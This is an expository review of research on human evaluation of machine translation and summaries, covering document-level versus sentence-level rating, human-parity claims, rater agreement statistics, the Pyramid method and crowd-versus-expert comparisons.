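The 2020 design combined seeing a whole text with giving it a single score. *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation* (Castilho, 2021) separated the two. Eight professional translators, in two groups of four, judged 14 texts with 513 sentences in all. The texts were news articles, product reviews, excerpts from two novels and a speech by Michelle Obama. Each group scored one test set as random single sentences. For the other, they saw each full text in a spreadsheet, scored it sentence by sentence and then gave it an overall score. They did not mark errors for whole texts.

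These are the results for each task, using Fleiss' κ, a version for more than two raters:

| κ | Set 1: random sentences | Set 1: sentences in context | Set 1: whole text | Set 2: random sentences | Set 2: sentences in context | Set 2: whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| Any error | 0.28 | 0.22 | – | 0.27 | 0.15 | – |
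| Type of error | 0.27 | 0.24 | – | 0.25 | 0.16 | – |
| Preferred translation | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Whole-text scores did worst in all six comparisons, a consistent result even though a single value such as −0.20 means little with only 14 texts split between two test sets. These translators had just scored every sentence of the text, so they can't have lacked information about it. Their comments suggest that the difficulty was in combining their judgements into one score. One had to weigh how many mistakes there were against how bad they were, and wrote that "it took some calculations". Another described texts with some great sentences and a few mistranslated key words, and found it hard to decide which should count for more. English teachers have the same difficulty when they score stories. Three of the eight translators gave their adequacy and fluency scores without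 rereading the text.

Raters agreed much more when scoring sentences in context than when scoring whole texts. Agreement was higher still for random sentences in eight of the ten comparisons, though often by only a few hundredths. Based on κ alone, there would be no reason to show raters the full text.

Castilho argues that when translators agree on random sentences, they sometimes agree on the wrong answer. In the speech, Michelle Obama tells an audience of London schoolgirls, "We love you." The machine translation was "Nós te amamos", which addresses one person. Every translator who saw the sentence by itself gave it full marks for adequacy and fluency and found no errors. The next sentence, "Thank you so much", became "Muito obrigado", the form a man uses, where a woman would say "obrigada". The translators who saw it in isolation also gave it full marks, although one commented that only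 the wider context could show the speaker's gender.

The translators who had the whole speech could see that something was wrong, although one of them didn't take the full context into account for either sentence. Their adequacy scores for the two sentences also varied widely, so seeing the context made the group more accurate but less unanimous.

According to Castilho, the context they needed was 79 sentences earlier. "Thank you so much" is sentence 105 of the speech, and the closest one that clearly shows the speaker is a woman is sentence 26. Obama mentions "my husband" near the end, but that doesn't prove she is a woman. Most cases are less extreme. In an earlier survey by Castilho and two colleagues, native speakers judged that just over a third of 300 sentences needed context beyond the sentence itself. Of those, 23% needed more than the two previous sentences.

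Missing context can also cause disagreement. In the 2020 study, one translator decided that a sentence about football had lost all its meaning because the machine had missed the football terms. Two others thought it had kept all its meaning, apparently because they didn't know it was about football. One of them couldn't tell whether "Hazard" was a name.

The fatigue ratings also reversed. On the same six-point scale, where a higher score means less tiring, sentences in context scored 4.62 and random sentences 3.75. With the full text, the translators found the translation easier to understand (5.12 against 3.87) and the errors easier to spot (5.12 against 4.5). So reading a whole text probably didn't exhaust the first group. The single score and the awkward software are likelier causes, but Castilho didn't ask the second group how tiring the overall scores were. That group did find it harder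 to give a text one adequacy score (4, where 6 is very easy) than to assess sentences in context (5).

It is less clear whether context saves time. WMT's annotators took 68% longer per task in 2020, when the whole document stayed on screen, than in 2019, when they saw its segments one after another. Grundkiewicz and colleagues infer that the annotators were reading the context. They also suspect that the 2019 layout, which showed the complete text as a block at the end, overloaded annotators on long documents and pushed them towards "safe" scores.

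### What the full text doesn't repair

Castilho recommended that researchers stop using random sentences, and the field has largely moved to scoring segments with the document in view. Seeing the context prevents errors like the misjudged "Thank you so much". Raters also no longer have to combine their judgements into one document score, which translators found hard, because a program averages the segment scores. But that average doesn't measure qualities that belong to the text as a whole.

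Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested this with deliberately inconsistent documents. They had ten professional translators rate Korean translations of English texts from WMT 2025, using ESA's error marks and segment scores. Some documents came from a single system. Others combined segments from several systems, so names, terms and the level of politeness could change from one segment to the next.

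The raters scored the consistent documents at 86.1 on average and the stitched ones at 86.9. They marked 2.31 errors per segment in the consistent documents and 2.37 in the stitched ones, and errors did not build up at the joins. The inconsistency was still easy to see. When three raters compared 102 pairs of matched passages and had to say which was by a single translator, they picked the consistent one 87% of the time.

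Kim and colleagues conclude that raters notice incoherence but that ESA gives them nowhere to record it. However, ESA lets raters highlight any word, including a name whose spelling has changed, so they may instead look for consistency only when asked about it. The result also covers only one kind of incoherence in one language pair. The stitched documents kept every sentence in the right order, and Kim and colleagues didn't test errors such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

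Context doesn't make raters equally strict either. Krippendorff's α stayed below 0.25 in all the Korean conditions. Picinini and Castilho asked four professional translators to mark errors in the same 41 sentences, with the source and the full text in view. One translator marked 17 errors, another marked 48, and the other two fell in between.

All of these studies except WMT's used small groups of raters, partly because expert time is expensive and partly because recruits don't always finish the work. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) recruited 24 people to mark errors in Japanese-to-English translations for 33 companies, and only two finished.

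Castilho expected that giving each text a single score would remain a problem while systems translated sentence by sentence, because their output would keep mixing good and bad sentences. A system that translates a whole document at once may produce text of more even quality, which should be easier to score as a whole. The Korean ratings covered newer systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, but Kim and colleagues calculated document scores from the segments instead of asking translators to score whole documents.

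## Whether seeing the whole document changes the verdict

The dispute that drew researchers towards evaluating whole documents began in March 2018, when Microsoft announced a system that it believed could translate Chinese news sentences into English as well as a person.

### The claim of human parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined a machine as reaching human parity on a set of texts if its scores don't differ significantly from those of human translations. They used the 2,001 sentences of Chinese news from the 2017 WMT competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English version and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The sentences came in random order, without the rest of the article.

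Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a professional translation it had ordered for the test averaged 68.5. The difference wasn't significant, so this met the definition of parity. Google Translate scored 54.1, and the competition's own human reference text scored only 62.1. Hassan and colleagues stressed that the result covered one language pair and one kind of text, and that parity didn't mean error-free translation.

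The definition is weak because *no significant difference* can mean that two translations are equally good, or that the test was too small or too noisy to tell them apart. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) made this point about parity tests in general. Microsoft had at least 1,827 ratings for each translation, so the size of the test wasn't the obvious problem. Two teams instead examined the choice of sentences and raters, and the missing context.

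### Two teams test the claim again

About half of the Chinese sentences were originally English news that people had translated into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than original writing, so it should be easier for a machine to translate. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this had helped Microsoft's system.

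They took 49 articles from the same test set, 41 originally Chinese and eight originally English. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked three versions of each sentence: Microsoft's human translation, Microsoft's machine translation and Google's. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that gives each competitor one number (higher is better):

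| TrueSkill score | Human translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 |
| Originally Chinese, translators only | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| Originally Chinese, researchers only | 1.32 | 0.94 |

The human translation was significantly better on the articles originally written in Chinese, but not on those originally written in English. The translators saw a wider gap than the researchers, whose preference for the human version wasn't significant. The translators also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, although their κ was only 0.254, against 0.130 for the researchers.

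Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings, which came from crowd workers looking at isolated sentences. For sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored about five points higher than the machine translation on a 100-point scale, and the difference was significant in a model fitted to those sentences alone. So part of the parity result disappeared without better raters or added context.

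It is unclear how much context affected their new rankings, because every rater worked through the articles in order and saw the neighbouring Chinese sentences, and no comparison group worked without context.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared judgements of isolated sentences with judgements of complete articles of about eight sentences, using only articles originally written in Chinese. Professional translators saw Microsoft's human and machine translations side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. Four judged adequacy with the Chinese text in view, and four judged fluency from the English alone.

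| Translators' choice | Adequacy: sentences | Adequacy: articles | Fluency: sentences | Fluency: articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 49.5% | 37.0% | 31.7% | 22.0% |
| Tie | 9.1% | 11.0% | 17.3% | 28.5% |
| Human | 41.4% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 49.5% |

When judging adequacy, the translators had no significant preference between human and machine translations of isolated sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. For fluency, they preferred the human translations in both cases. In one article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw only the sentence with "WeChat mobile" would have had little reason to object.

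However, the drop in adequacy raters' preference for the machine, from about 50% of sentences to 37% of articles, depends heavily on two people. Two of the four raters had seen some of the test sentences in the full articles, so Läubli and colleagues left out their sentence ratings. The two remaining translators chose the machine for 49.5% of sentences and 36% of articles, while the other two chose it for 37% of sentences and 38% of articles. If the other two remembered the articles, we would expect their two figures to be similar, because they had the context all along. But they may also have preferred the human version from the start.

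### Context doesn't always favour the human

Both teams later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered a second human translation from another agency, which edited it heavily to make the English fluent. This time, seeing the whole article made the machine look slightly better. It won 41.0% of the adequacy comparisons against this translation for whole articles, and 34.6% for isolated sentences.

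The editing had lost some of the meaning. A bilingual member of the team checked 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them, and found that words that carried meaning were missing from 62 sentences in the edited translation, 34 in the machine translation and 22 in the first human translation. The machine translation had wrong words in 85 sentences. In 12, it had errors that needed context from outside the sentence and didn't fit another category. That 12 is an underestimate, because some inconsistent names were counted separately. Even so, the check suggests that a translator who could see the Chinese could have found most of the machine's errors one sentence at a time.

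WMT changed its procedure in 2019, using only original source texts and showing raters the segments of an article in order, one at a time. Its results still included new claims of human parity, and Toral (2020) tested three of them in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*. Translators and other bilingual speakers ranked the translations with the neighbouring source sentences on screen and the whole source article in a separate file.

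From English into Russian, the translators preferred the human version 42% of the time and the machine's 34%, a significant difference, so the claim of parity failed. From English into German, they split 37% to 35%. Toral found no support for the WMT raters' verdict that the machine was better than the human, but the claim of parity held. From German into English, the translators clearly preferred one human translation to the machine's but didn't prefer the other. A single non-translator preferred the machine's to both. Even with access to the article, the outcome therefore depended on the language pair, the raters and the quality of the human translation.

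### Do raters use the document?

Even if context can change a verdict, raters may not look at it when they have it. The best large-scale evidence on whether they do comes from WMT's 2020 change of layout, which put the whole article on one screen for most translations out of English and let raters change their scores until they finished the article.

Grundkiewicz and colleagues interpreted the 68% rise in rating time as a sign that raters used the context. Rating time rose by 37% for documents with fewer than ten segments and by 74% for those with more than 20. In 2020, raters spent an average of 86 seconds on the first three segments of a document and 51 on the last three, compared with 52 and 42 in 2019. Raters seem to have read ahead and then sped up, but they revised only 1.9% of segment scores.

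Whether the longer reading made raters agree more depends on the measure. Document scores had a higher κ in 2020 than in 2019, but averaged segment scores had a lower one. The κ calculation estimates chance agreement as if raters used every score from 1 to 100 equally often. Raters tend to cluster their scores, so it probably overstates their agreement. Krippendorff's α, which doesn't make that assumption, fell for document scores too, from 0.34 to 0.28 for the four languages that appeared in both years.

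Neither the time figures nor the agreement figures show the effect of the layout alone, because the articles, systems and many of the raters also changed between the two years. Grundkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the 2020 layout gave more reliable document ratings, but said a proper test would need the same documents and raters for both layouts. The time figures are more convincing than the agreement figures.

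Kim (2025), in *Context is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, studied what context contributes to a score. Two professional translators judged 300 sentences machine-translated from English into Korean, with the full documents available. For each sentence, they chose the relevant features from a list of nine, such as style, consistent reference and logical connection, and rated how well the translation handled each. They also scored the sentence for errors and gave it an overall score out of 10.

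Both translators marked at least one feature of the wider text as relevant in every sentence, but their ratings of these features explained only about 11% of the variation in their overall scores. When Kim added the sentence's error score to the calculation, the figure rose to 54%. So the translators based their overall scores mostly on whether the sentence was right.

The first half of that finding is weaker than the second. The list included information density and control of terminology, which a translator can often judge from one sentence. In an earlier round, three translators labelled 809 sentences by how much context each needed. They labelled some as needing none, although they often disagreed about which ones. That fits better with the survey by Castilho and two colleagues, in which just over a third of sentences needed context. The 11% comes from only two raters, whose individual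 figures were 12% and 9%. All the translations came from a strong system, so there were probably fewer serious context errors to mark down.

### Single segments, real documents and stitched documents

Kim then led the study of stitched documents, in which ten translators scored inconsistent Korean texts as highly as consistent ones. In a third condition, the translators saw single segments with no surrounding text. Two translators rated each of 3,070 translations in every condition, producing 18,420 ratings.

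| | Single segments | Real documents | Stitched documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 100) | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Seconds per segment | 76 | 61 | 56 |
| Agreement on segment scores (α) | 0.172 | 0.155 | 0.225 |

Kim and colleagues chose 3 points as the largest difference they would regard as negligible, whereas Microsoft had relied on the absence of a significant difference. They then tested whether the real differences were smaller than 3 points, and all of them were. Ratings like these, which the field calls document-level, therefore seem to consist mostly of judgments about segments.

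The result for system rankings is less clear. When Kim and colleagues ranked the nine systems and the human translation by score, 5 of the 45 pairs came out in a different order for real documents than for stitched ones. Kendall's τ, which measures how similar two rankings are, was 0.78, where 1 means the same order. The uncertainty range was 0.54 to 0.91, and its lower end was below the 0.667 minimum they had set for calling the rankings equivalent. The 14 automatic metrics in the study had a τ of 1.00. This is unsurprising for six of them, which process each segment without its surrounding text.

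Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to systems with nearly equal scores. That explanation fits three of the five pairs, but not IRB-MT and Yolu, two WMT entries. IRB-MT led Yolu by 5.9 points in real documents and trailed it by 0.5 in stitched ones.

| Average score | Single segments | Real documents | Stitched documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemTrans | 86.40 | 82.80 | 86.47 |
| IRB-MT | 81.45 | 85.13 | 82.23 |

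GemTrans lost 3.6 points when raters saw whole documents, and IRB-MT gained 3.7. Changes like these cancel out in an average over all ten sets of translations. Raters may have responded to something in the full texts, such as how consistent a system's style was. Or these systems may have been assigned unusually strict or lenient raters. The same two people scored every segment of a real document, whereas the stitched documents spread one system's segments across more raters. That would make scores for real documents noisier even if context had no effect.

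The same doubt applies to the strongest evidence that raters used the context. Scores for single segments predicted 52% of the variation in scores for stitched documents but only 20% for real ones. Kim and colleagues infer that raters considered real documents as wholes but judged segments in isolation when the text as a whole didn't make sense. They add that translators agreed slightly more about real documents as wholes (α = 0.19, against 0.15 for single segments) but less about the individual segments. These figures are all too low to be strong evidence.

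### Showing a document and asking about it

Kim and colleagues distinguish between presenting a document and judging it. A rater who sees the full text can notice that a name has changed, but may not think about the text as a whole, and the score may not reflect it.

The Korean raters' guidelines did tell them to mark inconsistent terms, shifts in politeness and breaks in logic, and to lower the score for the segment where these appeared. The guidelines also gave examples of each. In Korean, the verb at the end of a sentence shows how formal the speaker is being, and one stitched passage used three levels of formality in three consecutive sentences. The raters still didn't score it lower, but nobody had asked them a separate question about the document.

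Kim and colleagues' evidence that raters can notice the inconsistency comes from three researchers in the field, not from the ten translators who did the scoring. The researchers picked out the consistent passages, but they knew from the question what to look for. It is still unknown whether the translators noticed the inconsistency while scoring and left it unmarked, or never noticed it.

### Protocol, systems or attention

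In 2018, Läubli and colleagues asked translators which of two complete articles was better, and found differences that isolated sentences hide. In 2026, Kim and colleagues asked for a score on each segment, with the document as background, and found that showing the document barely affected the scores. The two results are compatible if what evaluators are asked matters more than how much text they see.

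WMT's 2019 data support the same conclusion. For translation from English into Czech, the gap in standardised scores between the human translation and a machine that had beaten a human the year before was 11–22% when raters scored isolated segments, 24% when they scored segments in article order and 39% when they scored whole documents. Moving from segment scores to document scores widened the gap more than showing the segments in order did.

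Castilho's translators agreed least when they gave a single score to a whole text. Comparing two texts may avoid some of that problem. In the 2018 study, κ for adequacy was about the same for articles (0.13) as for sentences (0.14), and κ for fluency was higher for articles (0.32) than for sentences (0.13). In the Korean check on which passage was by a single translator, α was 0.73, far higher than for any of the segment scores, although the researchers had deliberately made the inconsistency strong.

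Better systems may explain part of the gap between 2018 and 2026. Microsoft's 2018 system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep an app's name consistent. Newer systems can take in more of the text at once and may make fewer such errors, which would help explain why real documents and single segments scored alike. Better systems can't explain the result for the stitched documents, because the researchers added the inconsistencies themselves. The type of error may also matter. Calling one app by three names can confuse a reader about the facts, and "Twitter" is the wrong company even in an isolated sentence. But a shift in politeness sounds odd and usually leaves the meaning clear.

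It is harder to separate the effect of the raters' attention from that of the protocol. Läubli and colleagues mixed in articles with scrambled words to catch careless raters, and their translators missed only 1 of 40. Kim and colleagues' translators worked faster when they had a document, which could mean that the context helped them or that they stopped reading closely. WMT's raters slowed down when they had the full article, but they had already been reading segments in order before the change, so the two comparisons differ. A form that asks for a score after every segment also draws raters' attention to the segment.

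None of these teams gave the same translators the same articles in both formats. A study could have the same translators score stitched documents segment by segment, then choose between stitched and consistent versions of other articles on overall quality, without any mention of consistency. This would show whether inconsistency matters to them when they have to judge the whole text.

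## Judging summaries, where the source fixes the facts but not the choice

A rater can check a summary's facts against the source text, but the source doesn't determine which facts the summary should include, so the rater also has to judge whether it kept the right ones.

Nenkova and Passonneau noted in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004) that translation has a fairly precise criterion of quality, while earlier researchers had struggled to get stable human judgments of summaries. They started from the premise that no single best summary of a text exists.

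Asking people what matters in a text doesn't produce a firm standard either. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 experts rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for summaries in their field to answer particular questions, such as which condition a clinical trial treated. The researchers compared these ratings with what 13 language models kept as their summaries got shorter. Each model chose much the same content when it summarised the same text several times (α was roughly 0.75 to 0.80), but the models' choices matched the experts' ratings only weakly, and there is no way to tell from the source text which were right.

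*What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) warns that people who rate importance directly may disagree because they differ in what they know and what they mean by "important". The researchers instead collected five summaries of each text and counted how many mentioned a given person, place or thing.

### Counting the facts that several people kept

That count is a simple form of the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed to replace the procedure used at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), an evaluation campaign for summarisation systems. At DUC, one person wrote a 100-word model summary. A judge then estimated, in steps of 20%, how much of the meaning of each part of the model summary appeared in the summary under test. In an earlier study, judges repeated their own estimates only 82% of the time. Some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 and some machine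 summaries as high as 0.5, partly because competent writers lost points for choosing different facts from those in the model summary.

In the Pyramid method, several people summarise the same documents. An annotator groups parts of the summaries that express the same content into "summary content units", none longer than a clause. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. The few units found in every summary form the top of the pyramid, and the many found in only one form its base.

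Nenkova and Passonneau illustrate this with four summaries about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. All four said that two Libyans had been officially accused, and three gave the year of the indictment. The table adds two more facts from one of those summaries, with invented weights, and three invented summaries to score:

| Unit | Weight | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
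| Two Libyans were officially accused of the bombing | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| The indictment was in 1991 | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| The bombing killed 270 people | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Libya said the suspects couldn't get a fair trial | 2 | no | yes | no |
| A fact that none of the four people included | 0 | no | no | yes |
| **Sum of weights** | | **9** | **9** | **6** |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **1.00** | **0.67** |

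The score is the sum of a summary's weights divided by the highest sum possible with the same number of units. With three units, that maximum is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Summaries A and B both get full marks although they contain different facts, which a comparison with a single model summary wouldn't allow. One of Summary C's three units is something nobody else chose to include.

The formula would give a score of 4/4, or 1.00, to a summary that contained only the first unit. This mattered little at DUC, where the summaries were all about 100 words long, but it would matter wherever systems can choose their own length.

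To test the method's reliability, Nenkova and Passonneau independently divided four summaries about Philippine Airlines into units. Their agreement (α) was 0.81, and the final scores were similar whichever rater's units they used. The largest gap for any summary was 0.82 against 0.74. This is encouraging, but both raters had designed the method.

The greater difficulty with the pyramid method is the number of human summaries it needs. When Nenkova and Passonneau built a pyramid from a single summary, a text's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on whose summary they used. They concluded that a pyramid needs at least five summaries. One of the airline summaries scored 0.76 against a pyramid of three others and 0.52 against a pyramid of nine. It had left out four facts that proved common once more people had written summaries, including the president's part in ending a strike.

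### Smaller units, a single reference

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, made the method cheap enough to use on a large scale. They took one reference summary per article and split it into "atomic content units", each containing one fact and just enough context to understand it. Every unit had the same weight. Crowd workers then decided whether each fact appeared in the machine's summary. If the reference had the four Lockerbie units in the table and the machine's summary had three of them, the score would be 0.75.

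A second version of the score penalises summaries that are longer than the reference, since a longer text has more room for facts. The penalty can change how systems rank. In a test on news articles, the system GSum scored 44.5 out of 100 and BRIO scored 44.0, but GSum's summaries were about eight words longer on average. With the penalty, BRIO led by 37.2 to 34.9.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also asked workers from the same pool to give whole summaries a score from 1 to 5, in three different ways:

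| What the crowd workers judged | α |
|---|---|
| Whether single facts appear in the summary, added up for each summary | 0.76 |
| How similar the summary is to the reference (1 to 5) | 0.27 |
| How well the summary covers the important content of the article (1 to 5) | 0.22 |
| How good the summary is, without seeing the article (1 to 5) | 0.35 |

The gain is large, but the crowd workers had an easier job because whoever wrote the reference had already chosen what was important, and the researchers had written all the units. The 0.76 measures only whether people can recognise a given fact in a text. *QAPyramid* (2024) objects that units have no systematic definition, so different annotators will divide the same summary differently. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues accept that a practical definition may be impossible, but argue that every system is judged against the same list of units.

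That answers the objection if the aim is to compare how well systems reproduce the reference. But a summary that includes an important fact missing from the reference gets no credit for it. Nenkova and Passonneau had collected several summaries to avoid this problem, so part of the higher agreement comes from using one reference instead of several.

### Scores that barely depend on the article

Overall scores had another weakness besides low agreement. Across 12 systems, the scores crowd workers gave with the article in view correlated at 0.93 with the scores they gave without it, and at 0.88 with summary length. So even when workers could check the source, their scores for each system seem to have reflected what kind of text they liked, with a preference for longer summaries.

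The same pattern held for individuals. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 examples. Workers' scores with the article correlated more strongly with their own scores without it (0.40) than with other workers' scores with it (0.19). The sample is small, but the result suggests that the raters' existing preferences influenced their scores.

The winner also depended on the question. GPT-3, a large language model not trained on these news summaries, received the highest overall score (3.76), and the reference summaries received the lowest (2.94). In the count of matching facts, GPT-3 came last of four systems, with 0.27 against BRIO's 0.43. The overall scores favoured longer summaries, while the fact count favoured systems trained to imitate this kind of reference.

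### Experts and crowd workers on the same summaries

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared crowd workers with experts. Five crowd workers and three experts, who had written papers or a thesis on summarisation, scored 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, consistency (whether the summary's facts match the article) and relevance (whether it picked the important content).

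Judged by agreement alone, the crowd workers did better. Their α was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts in their first round. But the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. Three summaries of an article about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover show how this happened:

| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: crowd | Fluency: experts | Fluency: crowd |
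|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and accurate | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Factual errors and unclear pronouns | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but repeats words and phrases | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The experts distinguished factual problems from language problems, but the crowd workers gave nearly everything a score around 3. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers' general impression of each summary shaped all four of its scores.

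In a second round, the experts could see each other's scores and rechecked any of their own that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. Their α rose to 0.71, but they still disagreed most about relevance and coherence. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* similarly reports lower agreement on the clarity of summaries (0.68) than on their other qualities.

In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three researchers scored summaries of product information and reviews, then discussed every difference of two points or more until they were within a point of each other. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86, partly because a rule that removes large differences is bound to raise it. The first-round figures are more informative because the raters had worked alone. In that round, agreement was highest for faithfulness (0.79), which the raters could check,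 and lowest for specificity (0.61).

Independent ratings still diverge in recent work. *LOOMSUM* (2026) reports that three raters of long summaries of text and tables gave identical scores in 69% to 75% of cases, depending on the quality they were rating. All three scores were within one point of each other in 75% to 81% of cases. So when the raters disagreed, two of them were usually at least two points apart.

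Experts are also slow. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten doctors spent more than 120 hours on 200 summaries, or over half an hour per summary.

### Two hundred candidates, twelve survivors

If most crowd workers are unreliable and experts are expensive, researchers can look for the few crowd workers who judge summaries well. Zhang, Mille and colleagues did this on Mechanical Turk in *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022). They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, and 200 took part.

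The candidates read instructions with examples, then judged three summaries on six qualities with yes-or-no answers. To catch anyone who wasn't reading, one of the documents contained an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. This check eliminated 62 people, despite their excellent approval rates. Only 26 matched the researchers' answers perfectly or nearly so.

Those 26 could take a longer test of about an hour, scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well each captured the important information. Twelve finished, 6% of the original 200. One of the 12 had submitted most scores faster than a person could have read the articles. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found.

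Eight of the 12 then completed a task comparing machine summaries with a reference, and reached an α of 0.53. For 276 workers who hadn't gone through the selection, α was 0.08. The selected workers also agreed with each other more on importance than did three language researchers who took the same hour-long test.

The selected workers agreed with each other but, like the crowd workers in *SummEval*, had not been shown to agree with experts. On 50 questions from the comparison task, the correlation between their scores and expert judgments was 0.03, with an uncertainty range of −0.61 to 0.65, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or negative. Zhang, Mille and colleagues say that the selection procedure doesn't guarantee correct ratings.

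### Freelance writers against a language model

The reference summaries in these datasets create a separate problem. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, examined two standard collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, whose references were not written as stand-alone summaries for readers. The CNN/DailyMail references are the bullet points that the websites published with their articles, and the XSUM references are the bold opening sentences of BBC news stories.

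Crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to its article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The references did worse than most of the machine summaries. In XSUM, the workers found only 37% of the references faithful. This may be partly because the standard version of the dataset removes the bold sentence from the article, so a fact that appeared only there would look invented. In *SummEval*, the experts gave the CNN/DailyMail references 3.26 for coherence, while the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, got 4.16. Some references included links inviting the reader to click for more news.

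Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues then paid six freelance writers $4 per article to write summaries of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Crowd workers judged a sample of these in the same way:

| | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| The datasets' references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

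The machine was about equal to paid writers, but using the original references to represent human ability would have made it seem far better than people.

The researchers next had six people compare the writers' version with the machine's for 100 articles. Overall preference was evenly split, but α was only 0.07. Each rater had a fairly stable leaning towards one side, rather than judging at random, and these leanings cancelled out in the average. The two kinds of summary had very different styles. The stretches copied from the article averaged about 12 words in the machine's summaries and about two in the writers'. One rater had also written some of the summaries, and chose the machine's version 57% of the time despite writing in the opposite style.

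On the narrower question of which summary contained more facts, α was 0.32. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues call this moderate, though it would only be fair under the usual rule of thumb for κ. Still, the same raters agreed much more when they had something to count. The researchers had dropped questions about coherence and relevance because raters in a pilot study couldn't separate these qualities from their overall preference.

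### A different result in 2026

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues thought evaluation of single-article news summaries might be reaching its limits. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) judged human writers more favourably in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They compared human reference summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material ranging from news to very long documents and texts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers scored each summary on four qualities and ranked the six summaries of each text by overall quality, with agreement between workers (α) of 0.7 or higher.

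The human summary ranked above a model's summary 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue that raters in earlier studies favoured machine summaries because an overall preference mixes fluency with content. That may be part of the explanation, and it fits the finding that crowd workers liked longer summaries whether or not they had read the article. But raters in the 2026 study also ranked the human summaries higher overall, so a single overall judgment doesn't always hide their strengths. Scoring the separate qualities may have made these raters pay more attention to content. The documents were also different, and harder ones may give a human writer more chance to stand out. The higher agreement fits this,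 since raters agree more easily when the texts differ more.

The study also shows that faithfulness, which the source seems to settle, depends on how it is defined. A writer may explain a technical term using knowledge that isn't in the article. If "faithful" means "supported by the source", that explanation is an error even when it is true. In a set of science summaries, the human-written ones ranked below the average of the models on automatic fact-checks that used only the source. Their ranking improved when the checks also used outside knowledge.

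### Long summaries and smaller judgments

Most of these summaries were a few sentences long, and most of the articles were short. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries. Of the 44 that did, only 12 reported how much the raters agreed, and 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole.

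Krishna and colleagues tested whether judging smaller parts of a summary would help. Three raters judged each of 120 summaries, which covered science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and biomedical articles. In one version, raters scored the whole summary for faithfulness. In the other, they decided whether each clause was faithful, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses that passed.

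| Typical spread between raters' scores (standard deviation, 100-point scale) | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |

Some of the improvement comes from averaging, as with segment scores in translation. For the stories, the two versions also used different raters, so the protocol may not account for all of the rest. Both versions ranked the systems in the same order. The practical advantages are that fewer ratings give the same certainty and that a reader can see which clause a rater rejected.

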